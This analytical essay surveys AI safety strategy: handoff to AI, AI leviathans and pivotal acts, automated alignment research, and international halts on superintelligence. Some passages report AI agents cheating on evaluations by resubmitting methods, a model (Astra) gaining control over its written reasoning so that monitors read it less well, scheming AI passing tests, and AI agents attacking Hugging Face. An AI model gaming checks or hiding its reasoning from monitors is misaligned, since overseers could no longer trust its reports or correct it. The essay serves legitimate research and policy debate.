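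Six weeks is less than the two-month minimum of Greenblatt's range for Plan C. The record so far suggests that a leading company will voluntarily give up weeks. No company has yet let a close rival overtake it for the sake of safety, which a longer pause would probably require.

### A common limit

In November, OpenAI proposed a limit that every leading developer would respect. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for restricting how far superintelligence surpasses people. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested defining the first limit partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to exceed a certain score until they had made a specific improvement in monitoring AI.

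The published scores are logarithms of perplexity, and lower scores mean better predictions. On a sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki expects important new capabilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. If the logarithm is natural, as it usually is, a score of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of about 40%, and a score of 0.69 means a probability of about 50%.

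Companies can't compare these scores directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total score of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, they score 0.90 and 0.69 per token. The second model would appear to have reached Pachocki's danger zone even though it predicts no better than the first. Measuring the score per character would fix this, but companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

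Perplexity also ignores what a model learns after its initial training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure, for example with a very capable model that never used the letter Z. They think a perplexity limit would be useful, but less useful than other ways of slowing down.

Amodei wants legal limits on AI development. A qualified agency would decide how much safety must improve before developers pass each capability threshold, and regulators could block training runs that posed an unacceptable risk. He argues that compliance must be compulsory because one careless company could endanger everyone. He considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never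 explains how Anthropic would know this.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Under either law, the government would take over enforcement, and a company could slow down without falling behind its domestic rivals. It could still lose ground to developers in countries where the law didn't apply.

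## Exits secured by AI systems

In plans that rely on states or companies, people make the decisive choices and AI helps carry them out. Other plans rely on an AI system to secure the exit, though not always explicitly. An AI system is an actor in a plan, rather than a tool, when it makes the decisive choices and people cannot readily overrule or replace it.

*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) treats these two conditions as separate kinds of "handoff". People hand off trust when an AI could take power from them if it tried. They hand off decisions when the AI decides in practice, even if someone formally approves each step. Kokotajlo compares handing off decisions to a child king letting a grand vizier run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but predicting whether the kingdom will go to war requires studying the vizier.

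A right to overrule an AI means little unless the people who hold it can understand the AI's decisions, manage without it and make it stop. Similarly, a king may have the right to dismiss his vizier at any time, but to use it he has to understand what the vizier is doing and find somebody else to do it.

One commenter found the idea of handing off trust vague. A company's employees could destroy the company if they all acted together, but nobody would normally say that the shareholders had handed them trust. The commenter preferred to measure the amount of oversight and how far power is concentrated in one AI. Kokotajlo agreed that the analogy was a problem for his terms, and had already described both kinds of handoff as matters of degree. One can still ask of any plan which decisions people could reverse, and how quickly.

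### Three roles in a treaty

If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of AI training runs, an AI could help verify the treaty by searching satellite images and electricity records for hidden data centres. The AI is a tool if human inspectors investigate what it finds and their governments decide how to respond. It comes closer to being an actor if nobody can check its findings. Another of Kokotajlo's commenters calls this "epistemic handoff": a president who bases every decision on an AI's briefings has given up a good deal of control, even if he makes each decision himself.

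An AI that enforces the treaty subject to appeal is a harder case. It might switch off a suspicious data centre at once and let a panel from both countries review the decision. It remains a tool if the panel can judge the evidence and switch the data centre back on. But if the AI destroys the hardware, the panel can't reverse the decision. If the panel always approves the AI's decisions, it may have become a formality, or the AI may always have been right. The two governments could test whether the panel would object to a mistake by occasionally giving it a deliberately wrong ruling.

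An AI that enforces the treaty without appeal is an actor, even though people wrote the rules, because it decides what counts as a violation in cases the treaty didn't foresee. The arrangement still has an attraction. Kokotajlo suggests that two countries might want to promise to respect each other's sovereignty permanently but be unable to trust future human leaders to keep the promise. They might trust a suitably designed AI to keep it. The promise would be credible because neither government could take it back, so both would have to give up control to get this benefit.

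### The AI leviathan

An AI leviathan is an AI system, or an agency strengthened by AI, that keeps a monopoly on the development of dangerous AI. The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people need a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace.

Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a three-part essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, illustrates the reasoning with cheap glasses that can see through walls and clothes. Society could get used to having no privacy, line its walls and underwear with lead, or create a powerful agency to inspect everyone's glasses. An informal agreement not to use the glasses would fail, because each person gains by using them whatever others do. Hammond argues that when technology greatly increases the harm people can do to one another, the result tends to be either civil conflict or harsh enforcement.

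A ban on dangerous AI also needs somebody to enforce it. Human inspectors could probably watch the largest data centres, but better algorithms reduce the hardware that a dangerous system needs, perhaps eventually to a single laptop. A sufficiently capable AI could watch far more computers than people can and overpower anyone who refused to comply. Bostrom considers a global enforcement agency of this kind in *Superintelligence* (2014). Whoever first built transformative AI might impose it, or several countries might create it together.

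The leviathan would remove the enforcement problem, but only if it met some demanding conditions. It has to be aligned, since nobody could stop it if it weren't. It has to stay more capable than any illegal project, and its monitoring has to withstand hacking even though it would take in data from a vast number of machines it didn't control. Its builders also have to decide what it should forbid.

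Suppose a leviathan has a 30% chance of being misaligned and otherwise works perfectly. Its 70% chance of success is better than that of a human-run ban with a 50% chance of holding, and worse than that of a ban with an 80% chance. But people might notice that a ban was failing and try something else, while they probably couldn't recover from a misaligned leviathan. The leviathan should therefore be preferred only if its chance of success is more than slightly higher than the ban's.

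A leviathan would also make ordinary mistakes. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* raised the problem of false alarms in a network designed to disable any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. If a leviathan monitored two billion computers and wrongly disabled one in a million each year, it would disable 2,000 by mistake, some of which might belong to hospitals or a foreign army.

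The lock-in objection is that nobody might have the power to correct the designers' larger mistakes, such as defining dangerous AI too broadly or writing one country's political interests into the mandate.

Hammond shares this fear. In his essay, he warns of two disasters: the AI leviathan, which is a global surveillance state with a social credit system, and the collapse of governments that fail to adapt to AI. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) develops the same contrast between a "despotic" leviathan and an "absent" one, where the state loses its legitimacy to private groups with powerful AI.

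Hammond's alternative is a "constrained" (or bounded) AI Leviathan, in which governments adopt AI and gain strength but remain under society's control. He left the details for a fourth part. The third part describes what happens if the American government changes too slowly. By about 2045, private cities have taken over many of its functions, and engineers in one of them are about to switch on a superintelligence with nobody able to stop them. The scenario is a good argument against a weak state. But as a reply to the lock-in objection, the constrained leviathan is incomplete, because Hammond has so far said what it must achieve and not how it would work. He also intends it to preserve liberal democracy, not to stop AI development.

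The design is difficult because any way of correcting the leviathan is also a way of misusing it. Suppose five governments oversee the leviathan, and each has a 90% chance of supporting a correction the leviathan badly needs. If all five must agree, the correction passes only 59% of the time. If any one government can change the mandate alone, the correction is almost certain to pass. But if each government also has a 5% chance of falling under leaders who would abuse this power, the chance of abuse is 23%.

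Requiring three of the five looks much better, since the correction passes 99% of the time and the chance of abuse falls to about 0.1%. These figures assume that the governments decide independently, but all five might be taking advice from the leviathan.

### The pivotal act

Wei Dai's Pivotal Tool is an AI used to carry out a pivotal act, a single action that stops others from building dangerous AI. The AI doesn't have to govern anything afterwards. If people choose the act, the AI is a tool, and its developers secure the exit rather than the AI.

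It may be hard to keep the AI in that role. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that no "weak" pivotal act exists. He thinks an AI strong enough to stop every other project would be too strong for its limits to keep it safe. The developers would also rely on it to do something they couldn't work out for themselves. If he is right, they probably couldn't check its plan properly, and their approval would resemble the child king's.

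The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects even to planning such an act. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one safe project won't protect the world if it allows unsafe ones to continue, but he denies that the safe project should shut down the others by force. Before building AGI, the project would probably develop other surprising capabilities. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology.

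Critch argues that the intention does harm even if the act never takes place. A company that plans to attack its rivals has to hire people who are comfortable with that, and they are likely to distrust outsiders and eventually one another. Rivals hear about the plan when employees change jobs. They then fear for their own safety and race harder, and the company feels pressure to act before anyone can stop it. Critch thinks humanity should have an emergency means of shutting down out-of-control AI, but he doesn't want AI developers to prepare it.

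A commenter replied that people who favour pivotal acts have considered regulation but are more pessimistic about it. The commenter wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan for someone who can't persuade humanity to do it. The real disagreement is therefore about politics. The attack on Hugging Face gave outsiders an unplanned demonstration of the kind Critch had in mind, but the American government responded mainly with the voluntary accord, which is far from a substitute for a pivotal act.

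Critch prefers a "pivotal process" that spreads the change across many institutions. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He suspected that the process sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. He is right that a pivotal process would also need coercion, but an openly negotiated one seems less likely to provoke a desperate race than one company's plan to disable its competitors.

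### Handover

In a handover, people give AI systems responsibility for safety research and later for wider decisions. Greenblatt and Stastny's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes a complete handover, in which AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, deal with threats from other AI projects and make the strategic decisions. By then, people have no safeguards that would hold if the AI turned against them. Greenblatt and Stastny would much prefer to have more time, but think this may be the best option for developers who can't get it.

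They recommend handing over to AI that is only slightly more capable than the job requires, roughly at the level of the best human experts. Weaker AI is less likely to be scheming (pretending to be aligned while pursuing other goals), and people can check its work more easily. It would still be fast: at thirty times human speed, which they consider possible, each copy would do two and a half years' work in a month. They estimate that if the handover starts well, the AI has perhaps a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with a lead of about a month.

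The estimate depends on each generation of AI making the next one more trustworthy. As with yearly risks, a constant risk per generation accumulates. At 2% per generation, the chance of getting through ten generations safely would be about 82%. If the risk started at 2% and halved with each generation, the chance would stay at about 96% no matter how many generations followed. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this self-improving process exists, but they don't know how good the first AI must be to start it.

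People give up a different safeguard at each step, so each step needs different evidence. The first three rows below follow Greenblatt and Stastny's requirements, and the last row adds what handing over public decisions would seem to need.

| What the AI does | What people give up | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research that people check | Doing the work themselves | Safeguards that would catch sabotage even if the AI attempted it |
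| Safety research that people can't fully check | Verifying the results | Strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, and success on similar problems whose answers the testers know |
| Building its successors and setting safety strategy | Control over later AI systems | Judgement comparable to the best human experts', and alignment that lasts through years' worth of work |
| Wider decisions, such as negotiating treaties | Practical control over policy | Aims that match the public's, public consent, and a tested way to take the decisions back |

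Good behaviour in tests is not enough for the second step or anything beyond it. A scheming AI would behave well in a test, and so might an AI that merely recognised it was being tested. Somebody might also have tampered with an AI's training so that it changes its behaviour later. Greenblatt and Stastny want developers to rule out these possibilities before trusting the tests. They mostly assume that someone has already dealt with scheming, so their proposal leaves out much of the difficulty.

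Even proof that the AI was honest and obedient would not be enough for wider decisions. Kokotajlo compares the choice to hiring the head of a nonprofit. The board might be sure that a candidate would never deceive it and still reject her because she would take too many risks or lead the organisation in a direction it didn't want.

How much evidence people should demand also depends on the danger of waiting. If handing over carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and waiting carries a 40% risk, handing over is the better choice, though still a terrible one. If governments could reduce the risk of waiting to 10%, the same evidence would no longer be enough. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which would give researchers more time to find out whether they could trust the AI.

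Kokotajlo expects leaders to trust AI systems too early and let them make decisions too late. The systems might then be able to take over the world while people were still slowing down AI's useful work. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* predicts that if people handed decisions to aligned AI, the pace of change would increase at first and then, perhaps within weeks, slow down. The AI systems might judge the pace too dangerous, as people had before them, but be better at negotiating an agreement to reduce it. They would then have secured the exit by solving a coordination problem that people could not.

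Writers also disagree about how far the handover should go. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, argues for handing decisions to philosophically reflective AI, which might be wiser and more virtuous than people and less likely to make terrible moral errors. Greenblatt and Stastny want people to keep control of long-term questions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. Their position is safer for now because researchers have no agreed answers for testing an AI's moral judgement, as they do for some scientific problems.

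### Succession

A few thinkers would go further and deliberately let AI replace humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has also welcomed the prospect of AI succeeding humanity. On this view, people should step aside once they have nothing left to contribute.

Succession could be a victory for the AI systems if they have experiences and interests of their own. It could also be a victory for people who want intelligence to continue, whether or not humanity survives. For nearly everyone else, it would be the catastrophe that a theory of victory is supposed to prevent. If the AI systems weren't conscious, there might be nobody left to benefit.

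If a definition of victory only required the risk of human extinction to be negligible from now on, it would be met even if humanity were already extinct. Most definitions avoid this by requiring that humanity survive and be able to plan its future. They also don't count one group's ideal as a victory for everyone, so a worldwide theocracy would not qualify, even though it might delight its believers.

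A gradual and voluntary succession is harder to classify. If, over several centuries after the exit, most people chose to upload their minds or have AI descendants, and anyone who wanted to remain human could do so safely, they would have used humanity's options rather than lost them. People would never have that choice under a plan that reaches the exit by replacing them.

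## Alignment first

Plans for the AI transition also differ in which problem people must solve before the other steps can work. Many technical researchers think that problem is alignment, but "alignment first" can mean three things: that researchers must solve alignment before anything else, that later steps will fail without it whenever they happen, or that it should get priority for money and talented people.

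A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Someone who supports a temporary moratorium may agree that nobody should build superintelligence until researchers have solved alignment, but still want governments to sign a treaty first to give researchers time to solve it. She may also want most new funding to go to diplomacy if alignment research already has wealthy backers and diplomacy has few.

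### Three pillars

The three-pillars model of AI strategy is a way to compare such positions. The first pillar is technical alignment, which includes being able to tell whether an AI is aligned. The other two are careful deployment decisions by developers who could release a powerful AI, and coordination among them. Success takes 100 points across the three pillars. A plan could get about a third from each, or 90 from one and five from each of the others. The points are only illustrative, since nobody can measure them.

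At one extreme, researchers find a complete and cheap solution to alignment and send it to every developer in the world. Even badly run companies in a fierce race would probably use it. At the other extreme, alignment research goes badly and diplomacy fails, but the American and Chinese governments both understand that releasing their AI could destroy the world, so neither releases it for 50 years, until somebody solves alignment. Success in this second scenario depends almost entirely on careful deployment decisions, but ending the standoff still requires alignment.

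Most plans therefore need much the same things, but in different orders and proportions. Greenblatt's Plan A and Plan D both lead towards AI that people can trust, but Plan A depends far more on coordination. A permanent ban on superintelligence is the main exception, because it depends almost entirely on coordination.

Adding up points makes the pillars look more interchangeable than they are. A company that can't tell whether its AI is aligned can't make good decisions about releasing it, however cautious its managers are. A reliable way to read an AI's intentions would earn many points for alignment and also make good deployment decisions easy, which is a reason to give alignment priority for resources. But coordination also helps alignment, since every year of delay gives researchers another year to work on it, so the model doesn't determine which pillar should come first.

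### The case for starting with alignment

The argument for putting alignment first has four premises:

1. People will build very powerful AI.
2. Aligned AI can protect the world from the dangers that remain, including unaligned AI.
3. Researchers can solve alignment in the time available.
4. Whoever solves it will use it well.

Supporters of a halt dispute the first premise and worry that it is self-fulfilling, because each company builds the technology believing that the others will. Supporters of alignment research reply that it is worth doing even if a halt has a fair chance of success, since the halt might fail or end. That is a good reason to work on alignment, but not to neglect the halt. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) take this kind of precaution for Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030,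 so they concentrate on methods that developers could add to current training at short notice.

Turchin and colleagues objected to the second premise in 2019 on the grounds that one safe AI doesn't make the others safe. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about misuse: if only some developers block dangerous uses, attackers can switch to another developer's AI. Supporters answer that aligned systems could help other developers with their research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and take up the economic opportunities that a rogue AI would need to grow.

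How well this works depends on the "alignment tax", the extra cost or loss of performance of making an AI aligned. If the tax is close to zero, developers have little reason to skip alignment. If an aligned AI costs twice as much to run, some developers will skip alignment unless somebody stops them, so the plan also needs coordination.

Researchers may also run out of time. OpenAI admitted in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that no known solution would keep working however capable AI became. And if people misjudge an AI able to seize power, they may not get a second try. Supporters reply that researchers can learn a great deal from survivable failures in weaker systems. They add that human researchers only need to align an AI good enough at alignment research to continue the work, and don't have to find a permanent solution themselves.

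### Using AI to align AI

This last reply has become the main version of the alignment-first plan. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes it as a loop. People start with an AI they have good reason to trust. Many copies of it work with human researchers on ways to align a slightly more capable successor, and together they estimate the probability that the successor is scheming. If the probability is low enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps align the next model. People hand over more of the work in each round. Proponents hope each step is small enough for the current AI to manage.

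OpenAI's 2022 plan built up to this in three stages. The first was training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the training favours the ones they prefer. OpenAI had already trained its InstructGPT models this way. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model 100 times larger, although the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's original training.

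In the second stage, AI would help people evaluate work they would struggle to judge alone. In one experiment, a model wrote criticisms of its own summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. In the third stage, AI systems would do the alignment research, and human researchers would mostly review it. OpenAI believed evaluating such research is much easier than producing it. In 2023 it set a more specific goal of building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher that it could run on vast amounts of computing power.

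OpenAI recognised that the loop might never start, because the least capable AI that could help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use unless somebody had aligned it first. This bootstrapping worry is serious because the whole plan relies on a trustworthy first AI.

Jan Leike, one of the plan's three authors, described another difficulty in a March 2022 post that *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes. Day-to-day alignment research resembles other AI research, so an AI that can do alignment research may speed up other AI research even more than it speeds up alignment. As a small example, the work on InstructGPT taught OpenAI something about alignment but also made the company's product much more useful.

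Google DeepMind relies less on the loop. Shah and colleagues want to automate alignment research where feasible to speed it up, but automation is not their main goal. Their plan against misalignment has two lines of defense, one in how the AI is trained and one in case that training fails.

The training relies on "amplified oversight", which aims to provide feedback as good as a person would give if she understood all the AI's reasons and could reflect as long as she liked. For example, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. If one copy hides a subtle error, the other gains by exposing it. Developers would also search for unusual situations in which the model behaves badly and train it on those.

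The other line of defense is to treat the AI like an employee who might be a spy. The developer limits what it can access, records what it does, and has a cheap monitor pass suspicious cases to a more capable one. Shah and colleagues advise caution about training the AI on the monitor's verdicts, because it might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

The approach covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later. It depends on several conditions, including that AI capabilities don't jump suddenly. If that holds, developers can test each method on one generation of AI before they need it for the next.

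### Checking work that people can't do

OpenAI's claim that evaluation is easier than production is true of a mathematical proof or a piece of code with clear tests. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that it fails for some of the most important tasks in alignment research, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One is deciding what a safety test implies about situations too dangerous to test. Another is combining many pieces of evidence into a single estimate of risk.

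Combining evidence can go badly wrong even if every piece is sound. Suppose a developer runs five tests for scheming, each of which misses a scheming AI 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all five tests miss it only about 0.03% of the time. But suppose half of each test's misses happen because the AI recognises that it is being tested, and an AI that recognises one test recognises them all. Then all five miss it about 10% of the time. A developer who assumed independence would underestimate the chance of missing a scheming AI by a factor of about 300.

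Human researchers make such mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find, partly because training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some errors may also be so strange that nobody looks for them. For instance, an AI doing research might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose an error like this, but in alignment, people might discover it only after they had deployed a misaligned AI.

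None of this requires the AIs doing the research to be scheming. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* treats scheming as a separate possibility, since a scheming AI would try to get its errors past the reviewers. He suggests using AI heavily for experiments, including ones that improve the methods for checking everything else. This order seems right, though it only helps if the better methods are ready before developers need them.

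### Evidence from 2026

AI can already do some alignment research well. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents did better than human researchers.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers a wider range of problems. It addresses ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, train a small model for about 30 minutes and test it on three to five benchmarks. The rules forbade copying good behaviour from a stronger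 model, and an automatic check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

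Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers tackled. Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison, because the agents could try roughly 150 methods and learn from the results, while the people could not revise theirs. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

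The experiment closest to the loop used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is encouraging, but Sonnet and Opus were only two points apart on Epoch's capabilities index, a quarter of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The early version of Opus had also received some training on alignment-related data. The loop would need many such steps, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training.

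*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* was later retitled. The new title drops "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", which fits the evidence better because the agents worked on failures that people had already identified and knew how to measure. The agents therefore avoided most of the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. A monitor detected the cheating partly from their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal their cheating this way.

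OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a change of that kind the following month. A second model read Astra's chain of thought and tried to work out what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced its answer. It succeeded less often than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less. Astra also had more control over what it wrote. Testers gave both models problems along with an odd instruction about their reasoning, such as to alternate capital and small letters. When their reasoning was of similar length, Astra obeyed more than half the time and Sol less than a fifth.

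A model with that much control might write innocent reasoning while doing something harmful. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a hard task inside unrelated text, so the danger may be limited to tasks it can do without written reasoning. But OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more such tasks than earlier models could.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the findings come largely from tests in which people told Astra to evade its monitors. It also reports that Astra was better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Both points are fair, but Astra's reasoning was also less informative when nobody had told it to hide anything. Astra's better behaviour is not enough reassurance if testers may be unable to recognise good behaviour in the next model.

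OpenAI's Astra model runs information through the same layers repeatedly. Outside experts feared that competitors would extend this technique until people could not read their models' reasoning at all, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Kokotajlo replied that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry-wide standard. If he is right, alignment research will lose one of its main tools unless competing companies agree to keep their models' reasoning readable.

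Neither result is strong evidence about superintelligence. Chen and colleagues' agents repaired known faults, mostly in small models, and a superintelligence might have faults that no benchmark covers. Astra's tests measured how well people could monitor one model, not whether its goals were dangerous. Researchers may also find replacements for reading the chain of thought, such as monitoring a model's internal activity. OpenAI says it will not let monitoring worsen past a certain limit unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment.

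### What obedient AI would leave unsolved

Even if the technical problem were completely solved, the fourth premise, that whoever solves alignment will use it well, could still be false. An aligned AI could help people who intend terrible things. Two governments with perfectly obedient AI could still go to war, and each might be quicker to put AI in charge of weapons because they trusted it to follow orders. A terrorist could ask for help with a biological weapon. A president or chief executive could use obedient AI to seize power, because it would replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused.

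OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that someone would have to decide whom AI should be aligned to, but left the question out of its plan. Shah and colleagues would address misuse by giving only vetted users access to dangerous capabilities and by protecting the models from theft. These measures could stop a terrorist, but not the developer itself or a government that had taken control of it. Shah and colleagues also set aside "structural risks", harms that arise from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact and that no single one of them could prevent. An arms race is one example.

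Supporters might reply that a company careful enough to solve alignment would probably be careful with the result. But the company would have to decide whether to share its solution. If it kept the method secret, other developers might build unaligned AI. Publishing the method, as OpenAI said in 2022 that it wanted to do when safe, would reduce that danger but also help create many owners of obedient AI, and the company could not vouch for them all. Publishing therefore makes the second premise more likely to be true but the fourth less likely.

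A better reply is that developers could train AI to refuse certain orders, such as to help with a coup, even from its owner. This might prevent some of the worst outcomes. However, an owner who controls the training could remove the refusal, so outsiders would need a way to check that it was still there. People would also have to agree on which orders an AI should refuse. A government is unlikely to accept limits on its own military AI unless its rivals accept them too.

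Alignment is still a prerequisite for any plan that involves superintelligence, because even a wise and democratic government couldn't safely use an AI that pursued other goals. But that doesn't mean alignment should be solved first. If obedient AI arrives before there are rules about who may command it, its owners will be in a strong position to write those rules.

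## Coordination first

People who put coordination first argue that time is short. Researchers may need decades to solve alignment, according to Barnett and Scher, and AI capable of causing a catastrophe could arrive in the 2020s. Competition leaves even less time, because a developer that slows down alone gives up its place to a less careful one. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for weakening its promise to pause. They conclude that states have to agree to limit AI development before researchers can finish work on alignment and defense.

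The argument fails if alignment turns out to be easy, or if AI helps researchers solve it quickly. It also has a timing problem, since governments may not agree to anything until something frightens them. Barnett and Scher discuss "warning shots", incidents alarming enough to provoke a serious response but small enough to survive. They point out that evidence of danger that convinces some people doesn't convince others. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents looked like a warning shot, but the main American response was a voluntary accord.

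### Pauses and permanent bans

A temporary moratorium provides time for something else, such as alignment research, while an indefinite moratorium is itself the endgame and so has to meet a much higher standard. A treaty with a 2% chance of collapsing each year might be good enough for a ten-year pause, but it would almost certainly collapse within 200 years.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) comes closest to proposing an indefinite ban. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who also works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. He wants governments to prohibit AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the top human level. Developers could still build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these properties or has it in a weaker form. He accepts that humanity might eventually choose to build more powerful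 systems, but only after it has the science and institutions to do so safely. He thinks solving alignment would not be enough, because a few companies could still absorb most of the economy and rival states could go to war over the technology.

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a 20-year ban on building superintelligence. Countries would first pass laws to impose the ban, then create international institutions to keep it stable, and finally develop transformative AI under human control.

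Barnett and Scher set no date. Under their plan, governments would build an Off Switch and, when they decided to use it, begin with a short pause of months or years. A moratorium would follow, which could last decades or even centuries.

A moratorium with a fixed end date is easier to plan around, but researchers might not have solved alignment by then. A moratorium that lasts until they succeed avoids this problem. But if they never succeed, it becomes an indefinite ban, and its designers may not have built it to last that long.

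### How a halt would work

Governments first have to decide what to prohibit. Aguirre proposes hard caps on the amount of computation that developers may use to train an AI and to run it. The second cap would limit how fast an AI could operate. Computation is convenient because it is measurable, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Barnett and Scher warn that if someone could make an existing model dangerous with a little extra training, the limit would have to be very low. A limit that low would also restrict a great deal of harmless work.

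The next step is to control the hardware. Training the most capable AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, which governments can count and only a few companies can make. Aguirre wants manufacturers to build the caps into the chips, much as they build security features into phones. Existing chips are harder to control. Some may be in military facilities that no country would open to foreign inspectors, and governments might have to gather the rest at a few sites to prevent smuggling.

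Verification could begin with methods that reveal little about what a data centre is doing, such as measuring its power use or restricting the connections between its chips. If these raised suspicions, inspectors could visit the data centre and examine its records. The breakout time matters most. This is how long a country would need to succeed at a prohibited activity once it started. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project. A project that takes a year would escape discovery about 7% of the time, while one that takes three months would do so about half the time.

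Someone then has to respond to violations. Barnett and Scher leave most of the details to future research, but they expect responses to escalate from private diplomacy to stronger measures. Countries that complied could share in the benefits of permitted AI, so a violator would have something to lose. Within a country, Aguirre would make developers of the most dangerous systems pay for any harm they caused, even if they had not been careless. Governments could introduce this liability before they had a treaty. They could also put an AI in charge of enforcement, but a mistake in its design might then be permanent.

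Finally, a temporary halt needs a condition for lifting it. Barnett and Scher would lift it once there is justified confidence that further development won't cause a catastrophe. They admit that researchers don't yet have even a theoretical plan for reaching that confidence. In the meantime, governments would permit AI that posed little risk, such as narrow systems for medicine, and permit more as understanding improved.

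"Justified confidence" does not specify who has to be confident. A country that expected to lead after the halt would probably be convinced by the evidence of safety sooner than its rivals. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for both a broad scientific consensus and strong public support, which would make it harder for one government to declare the condition met.

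The United States could also halt alone at first and use its lead to negotiate. Barnett and Scher think a domestic halt would show other countries that the United States took the danger seriously, because halting would be a sacrifice. But if its lead is only a few months, negotiators would have to work extremely fast, and a simultaneous halt with China would be safer for both countries.

### Would states keep the agreement?

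A simple game shows when a state would gain by cheating. Two equally matched states have agreed to halt, and each values this outcome at zero. If one of them builds superintelligence alone, it gains W with probability 1 − p and loses L in a catastrophe with probability p. The expected value of breaking the halt is (1 − p)W − pL, which is positive only if p is below W/(W + L). If W is 10 and L is 100, the threshold is about 9%.

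A selfish state decides whether to keep the agreement using its own estimate of the risk, which may differ from an observer's. If it put the risk at 20%, it would keep the agreement, but at 5% it would expect to gain 4.5 by cheating.

Even a government that accepts the 20% figure may race if it expects its rival to. Suppose that a state also loses 10 if its rival wins safely, that two racing states are equally likely to win, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20% whether one state races or both do. The table gives the first state's expected payoffs.

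| | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State halts** | 0 | −28 |
| **State races** | −12 | −20 |

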